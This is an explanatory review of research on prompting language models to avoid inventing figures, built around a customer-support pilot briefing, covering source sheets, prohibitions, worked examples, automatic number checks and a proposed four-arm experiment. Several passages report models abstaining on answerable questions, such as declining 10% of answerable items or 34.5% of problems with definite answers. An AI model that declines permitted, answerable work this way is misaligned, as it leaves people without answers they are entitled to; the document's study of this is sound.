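Models follow word limits only loosely. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, models hit a target of 5 to 12 words only about half the time. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) finds that asking for a word count close to the model's usual length often changes little. Asking for bullet points doesn't reliably shorten an answer either. In the study of brevity constraints, an instruction that shortened large models' answers by 60% shortened small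 models' by only 15%.

Models are much better at counting sentences. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) reports nearly perfect compliance with requests for a set number of sentences or bullet points. But the model wrote longer sentences when asked for fewer of them, averaging 50 words per sentence in one-sentence summaries and 22 in eight-sentence summaries. A manager who asks for one sentence may therefore get a long one with many figures.

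Cutting an answer off at a fixed length is cruder. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) report a quality score of 6.5 out of 10 for answers cut off this way, against 8.4 for full answers. Their method, which also checks whether an answer is complete before it stops, scored 8.0. One problem with a cutoff is that the core answer may come late. Poddar and colleagues found that it wasn't at the beginning in about 19% of the answers they labeled.

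A "no preamble" rule is meant to cut introductory text, which seldom contains figures. The table shows the padded briefing without its preamble, then without the closing summary and the unsupported claims as well.

| Text removed so far | Words left | Figures left | Invented figures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 | 9 | 3 |
| Opening sentence | 56 | 9 | 3 |
| Closing summary as well | 40 | 7 | 2 |
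| Savings and studies sentences as well | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Cutting the opening and the summary removes 28 words but leaves both false claims. A 25-word limit might not remove them either. The model could write, "The pilot cut response time by 20% and saved $180,000, in line with studies that show 35% savings." That sentence has 18 words, and two of its three figures are invented.

A short example can show the model what to keep as well as how much to write, especially if the example's savings line reads "not reported". However, the model may copy the example's numbers. The rule against extras in Chen and colleagues' test carries a different risk, but their result may exaggerate the harm of a simple "no preamble" rule because the instructions they tested also included "no disclaimers needed" and "just tell me directly".

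If the manager needs a length limit, the prompt can exempt missing data from it: "Use at most three sentences, plus a line for any item the note doesn't cover." A general reminder to check the facts may not be enough. Chen and colleagues added such a reminder to 134 requests in which Qwen3.5-9B had accepted a false premise, and the model then corrected the premise in only 20.5% of them. On the same requests, Llama 3.1 8B corrected the premise in 39.6% without the reminder and 38.1% with it.

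## The two methods together, with and without source material

Rewording a prompt can't give a model a fact it doesn't have. If the savings from a customer-support pilot appear neither in the training text nor in the prompt, a negative prompt or a worked example can at most get the model to answer "not reported". It helps more if a manager gets the figure from the finance department and adds it to the prompt. The model can then find the figure in the text and copy it, instead of reconstructing it from its parameters, where it often can't distinguish a learned figure from a guess.

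The model might also select the wrong figure from the note, for example by swapping the response times before and after the pilot. Anyone with the note can spot that quickly, while checking a recalled figure starts with a search for a source that may not exist.

### Source material versus prompt wording

In 2026, Lucic had Grok 4.1 Fast write nine documents from a prompt that included a sheet of statistics and nine from the same prompt without the sheet. On average, 91% of the numbers matched the sheet when the model had it and 45% when it didn't, a gap of 46 percentage points. In Lucic's other 2026 comparison, between flagging and prohibition, every prompt included the sheet, and the unsourced share was 7.7% with flagging and 1.6% with prohibition, a gap of 6 points. Lucic concludes that source material matters most, but acknowledges that the two comparisons measure different things.

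The same program did the matching in both conditions, but an unmatched number means something different in each. When the model has the sheet, an unmatched number is one it added or calculated. When it doesn't, an unmatched number could be a true statistic from another report, and a matched one could be luck. The 46-point gap therefore doesn't measure a fall in invented figures. The gap varied by topic, from 32 points for internal communication to 63 for AI-assisted software development.

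The second comparison also had much less room for improvement, because it started at 7.7%. In relative terms, the sheet removed about 84% of the unmatched numbers, and the prohibition removed about 79% of those that flagging left. The drops of 46 and 6 points therefore show only that adding the sheet had a larger effect than rewording the prompt, not that source material is nearly eight times as powerful as wording.

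Even the 6 points depend on the choice of baseline. Clarethium's data include four other sets of documents that Grok wrote with the sheet.

| Prompt, always with the sheet | Figures in six documents | Not on the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 473 | 1.7% |
| Plain request, plus a list of faults to avoid | 457 | 2.6% |
| The same, plus a flagging instruction | 517 | 10.3% |
| The same, plus a self-check at the end | 496 | 8.7% |
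| Prohibition (from the second comparison) | 630 | 1.6% |

According to the data files, the 1.7% comes from the matching program rather than a self-check, so it is comparable with the 1.6%. The prohibition did practically no better than a plain request, so its advantage over flagging seems to come mostly from the extra figures that flagging allows. Similar flagging prompts scored 7.7% in one experiment and 10.3% in another, so differences of two or three points between rows mean little.

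Clarethium also describes a two-step version in which the model first wrote the analysis with placeholders and then filled them from the sheet. With this version, 2.5% of the figures were unsourced, but the documents contained fewer than half as many figures as the documents written under the prohibition.

### When the source has gaps

Real notes are rarely as complete as these sheets. To test poorer ones, Lucic removed the sections most relevant to the request, about half of each sheet, and separately cut each sheet to five or six points. All the prompts included the prohibition.

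| Source material | Figures in six documents | Not in the supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Full sheet | 583 | 6 (1.0%) |
| About half the sections | 506 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Five or six points | 350 | 13 (3.7%) |

The difference between six unsourced figures and two is too small to show that gaps make a model more careful. In the last row, eight of the 13 figures were on the full sheet, which the model hadn't been given, so it had probably recalled them from training despite the prohibition. The other five were on neither version of the sheet.

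The customer-support note has only four numbers, so the shortest sheets are the closest match for it. These documents had a rate of 3.7%, but they averaged 56 sourced figures each, far more than five or six points are likely to contain. The model must have repeated many of them, or the program matched small whole numbers by chance. Either would make the rate look lower.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) is less encouraging, reporting that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the supplied text lacked the information to answer a question. Those models are old, but the difference in task may matter as much as their age. A model writing an analysis can move on to something the sheet covers, whereas a model answering a question needs one particular fact. Writing a briefing with a fixed savings line is more like answering a question.

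### The Cambridge study of repeated sentences

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) tested whether supplying a fact twice helps more than supplying it once. Six models each summarized the abstracts of eight papers on yeast biotechnology using seven prompts, producing 336 summaries. Each score below is the average of six measures of similarity between the summary and the abstract.

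| Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| "Summarise:" followed by the abstract | 0.545 |
| A request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| The same request, with five named sections | 0.576 |
| "Summarise:", with one key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| "Summarise:", with two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| "Summarise:", with one random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| "Summarise:", with two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

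Repeating sentences significantly raised the overlap in wording. More detailed instructions didn't help. Asking for a concise abstract significantly lowered similarity in meaning, and naming the five sections made no significant difference.

Repeating random sentences worked better than repeating key ones, which is odd if repetition helps by drawing attention to important facts. Repetition may simply make the model copy more of the abstract. ROUGE, the main measure of wording, gives more weight to how much of the original text reappears in the summary, so a summary that copied the whole abstract would get a perfect score and a concise one would tend to score lower.

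An answer can also overlap heavily with its source and still contain a serious error. Suppose the customer-support note includes the sentence "The pilot cut median response time from 50 minutes to 40." If the model writes "from 40 minutes to 50", every word still matches. Adding "and saved $180,000" wouldn't lower the share of the note's words that reappear either. But "Typical waits are now ten minutes shorter" is a fair paraphrase that shares only the word "minutes" with the original.

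Jaaouine and King acknowledge that no person checked the summaries. The study shows that repetition changes wording, but it gives no hallucination rate. None of its prompts contained a prohibition or a worked example, so it also provides little evidence about either remedy.

### Checking the numbers automatically

A program can compare the numbers in an answer with those in the source material before anyone reads the answer. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, describes a system for cardiac intensive care that does this. The system estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate and, if the risk is high enough, asks Claude for a three-sentence alert. The design puts every value that the model may use into the prompt, which also says "Do not speculate beyond the provided data." (The version Boulanger tested supplied only the risk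 scores and the five inputs with the most influence on them, without the full tables of vital signs, laboratory results and medications.)

For the customer-support briefing, a check of this kind would work as follows:

1. The program lists the permitted values: 6 weeks, 1,240 tickets, 50 minutes and 40 minutes. It can add approved calculations, such as the 20% fall in response time.
2. It extracts the numbers from the finished briefing, ignoring digits that belong to names or reference codes.
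3. It converts equivalent forms, such as "1.24 thousand" and "1,240", and applies a rounding rule.
4. It looks for each number on the list and calculates the share that it finds.
5. If the share is too low, it discards the text and fills in a fixed template instead.

Suppose the briefing says "Response time fell by 20%, from 50 minutes to 40, and the pilot saved $180,000." Three of the four numbers are on the list, so the score is 0.75. Boulanger's system discards texts that score below 0.90, so it would reject this briefing. But a text with ten numbers, one of them invented, would score exactly 0.90 and pass. A manager who wants to block every untraceable number has to set the threshold at 1.

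A strict threshold makes false alarms more likely, and they have been the main problem so far. The number check rejected three of 180 alerts. All three correctly included the phrase "within the next 12 h", but the programmers had left the 12-hour forecast period off the list. A separate check for demographic terms rejected four more because they contained the word "white", as in "white blood cell count". An earlier version of the number check mistook parts of a patient's reference code for medical values. Boulanger reports that every rejection on real output has been a mistake, so nobody knows how well the system would catch an actual invention.

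The check also misses many errors. A number can be on the list while the sentence around it is wrong, so "Response time rose from 40 minutes to 50" would pass. "The pilot produced large savings" would also pass because it has no number, and a program that looks only for digits would miss "half a million dollars". In the hospital system, a formatting fault labeled every change in a laboratory value as "rising", even when the value had fallen, and the number check couldn't detect an alert that repeated this error. Even the fixed template, in one example, named a factor that lowered the patient's risk as a main reason for the high score.

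Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a way to deal with correct numbers in the wrong place. Each permitted value becomes a record with an identifier, a description of what it measures, the entity and period it concerns, the value and the unit. The record for the 40 in the note might read "median response time, support pilot, end of pilot, 40, minutes". The model must attach a record's identifier to each number it writes. Software outside the model then compares the number with that record and displays a verification mark if the two agree, while a number without an identifier gets no mark.

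How closely a figure in an answer must match the recorded one depends on the use. Drug doses might require an exact match, while economic growth figures might allow rounding, so "6%" would be accepted for a recorded 5.7%.

This is safer than searching a list, because a 40 that refers to minutes can no longer verify a different figure that happens to be 40. But the software compares the number with the record and doesn't interpret the sentence, so if the model writes "40 agents" and attaches the response-time record, the number still gets its mark. The reader can find the error by opening the record, where the unit is minutes. Solatorio also warns that models may omit identifiers, leaving many correct numbers unmarked, and that readers may take a mark as proof that the whole sentence is right. The calculated 20% would need its own record.

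An automatic check may add little if the prompt already works well. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* tests an instruction to abstain, an automatic check that can block an answer, and the two combined.

The 2026 paper reports that, with the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, so the gate had nothing to block. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the gate lowered the hallucination rate from 6% to 4%. The two GPT-4o models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered, which the gate can't correct because it only blocks answers.

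### A full prompt for the briefing

This prompt combines the note, a restriction and two examples:

> Write a briefing on the support pilot for senior managers, in the format of the examples.
>
> EXAMPLE A
> Note: The returns pilot ran for 8 weeks and handled 2,100 returns. Median refund time fell from 8 days to 6.
> Briefing: The returns pilot ran for 8 weeks and handled 2,100 returns. Median refund time fell by 25% (from 8 days to 6). Savings: not reported.
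>
> EXAMPLE B
> Note: The invoicing pilot ran for 4 weeks and handled 800 invoices. Median handling time fell from 30 minutes to 27. Finance put the savings at $45,370.
> Briefing: The invoicing pilot ran for 4 weeks and handled 800 invoices. Median handling time fell by 10% (from 30 minutes to 27). Savings: $45,370.
>
> NOTE FOR THIS BRIEFING
> The support pilot ran for 6 weeks and handled 1,240 tickets. Median response time fell from 50 minutes to 40.
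>
> RULES
> Use only figures that are in the note for this briefing or that you calculate from it. Show the inputs to each calculation. Do not take figures from the examples or from memory. If the note has no figure for an item, write "not reported".

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Example A | Shows when to abstain, and how to present a calculated percentage |
| Example B | Shows that a savings figure belongs in the briefing if the note has one; the unusual amount makes copying easy to detect |
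| Note | Supplies the facts, under a heading that separates them from the examples |
| Permission to calculate | Keeps the valid 20% |
| Ban on other figures | Rules out the $180,000, the 35% and the $45,370 |
| "Not reported" | Gives the model something to write in place of a missing figure |

The rules come last because Google advises putting restrictions after the source material. If the model follows them, the briefing will read: "The support pilot ran for 6 weeks and handled 1,240 tickets. Median response time fell by 20% (from 50 minutes to 40). Savings: not reported."

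This exact prompt is untested, and it doesn't prevent every error. The model could still multiply 1,240 tickets by ten minutes and present the unsound result as time saved. The examples already demonstrate most of what the rules require, so a manager might get the same briefing with only the rules or only the examples.

### Studies that vary both methods

To find out whether each method adds to the other, an experiment has to test prompts with neither method, each alone, and both. A few studies come close to this design, but none counts invented figures.

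Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave three models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. Some prompts included a hint telling the model what to do if the question was unanswerable, and some included two examples. The table gives F1 scores for recognizing unanswerable questions in one of their three question sets. F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.

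| Model | Neither | Examples only | Hint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 37.3 | 52.6 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | 46.3 | 67.7 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| OPT-IML | 43.9 | 10.0 | 85.4 | 79.3 |

The hint produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding examples to it made almost no difference to two models and made the third slightly worse. But in prompts without examples, the hint lowered the models' scores on answerable questions by about 7% on average.

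These results don't fully separate the effects of the two methods, because the examples changed along with the hint. Both examples had answers in the prompt without the hint, like the filled set for the briefing, but one was unanswerable in the prompt with it, like the mixed set. An unanswerable example might have helped on its own, but Slobodkin and colleagues didn't test that.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested models on medical multiple-choice questions, some with essential details removed. Adding an option to abstain had a much larger effect than removing the details, while adding examples barely raised abstention. They chose the examples for similarity to the question, not to show when to abstain.

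Examples did much better in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models that control robots decline tasks they shouldn't attempt. On 1,000 tasks, the prompts contained an explicit policy on abstaining, a set of examples, or both. The examples included one abstention for each category of problem. With examples alone, the two models abstained on 90.5% and 76.0% of the tasks. Both models abstained most often when the prompt also contained the policy.

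Together these studies suggest that the content of the examples matters more than whether the prompt includes any. Examples that demonstrate abstention seem to encourage it, while ordinary question-and-answer pairs seem to have little effect or even discourage it. But this is only a reasonable guess because the tasks differ so much, and declining a robot task is very different from leaving a savings line empty.

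### A four-arm test for invented figures

A direct test would use four versions of the briefing prompt, all with the note: one with only the rules, one with only the examples, one with both, and one with neither. The two versions with examples have to use the same ones, to avoid the problem in the 2023 study. The two versions without the rules should contain a neutral instruction about as long as the rules.

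The number of documents depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the model invents 20% of its figures with neither method, and the test should detect a fall to 10%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of independent claims in each arm is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. For 0.20 and 0.10, this gives (0.990 + 0.420)²/0.01, or about 199.

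Claims in the same document aren't independent, because a model that invents one figure in a briefing is probably more likely to invent another. If each document has *m* claims and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many claims. With ten claims per document and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so each arm needs about 740 claims, or 74 documents, which makes 296 documents in all. A correlation of 0.1 would require 38 documents per arm, and 0.5 would require 110.

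The same correction greatly reduces the effective sample size of Lucic's experiments. The six flagging documents contained 454 figures, but at a correlation of 0.3 these carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. The 46-point effect of source material is large enough to remain convincing after the correction. The 6-point difference between flagging and prohibition in Grok could be due to chance, although the Gemini models showed the same pattern.

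Showing that the methods work better together requires a larger test. Suppose the rules alone lower the rate to 10% and adding examples lowers it to 6%. Detecting that difference requires about 721 independent claims per arm, or 267 documents with ten claims each. A test with 74 documents per arm could easily miss the difference and make it seem that examples add nothing.

A cautious prompt may also reduce the number of figures in a document, which would distort these calculations. A fixed list of items avoids this. Each note could cover 20 items and supply figures for only ten of them, so the model would have ten chances per briefing to invent a figure and ten to wrongly withhold one. *ExtractBench* scores these two errors separately, as hallucination and omission.

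Models can often abstain even when a question has a definite answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models abstained on 85.1% of the reasoning problems whose correct answer was "unknown", but also on 34.5% of those with a definite answer.

The 74 documents in each arm should come from 74 different notes, since 74 runs on one note would show only how the model handles that note. Each note should go through all four arms, in a new chat each time, so that no arm gets easier material. People who don't know which prompt produced a briefing should judge the figures that a matching program can't settle.

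The model's settings also have to stay the same across all arms. Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz, in *Configuration Over Content*, asked one model for literature reviews without supplying any sources, and checked 152 of its references. With reasoning switched on, the model fabricated one of 71 references. With it off, the model fabricated 21 of 54, and web search didn't reduce that rate. If the reasoning setting changed between arms, a difference this large could easily hide the effect of the rules or the examples.

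The experimenter could also measure the effect of source material by repeating all four arms without the notes, which would bring the total to 592 documents at the smaller sample size. The notes would then have to cover public facts, such as figures from companies' annual reports. If the notes described an unpublished customer-support pilot, a model without them should answer "not reported" to all 20 items, so the test couldn't measure how many correct figures the rules make it withhold.
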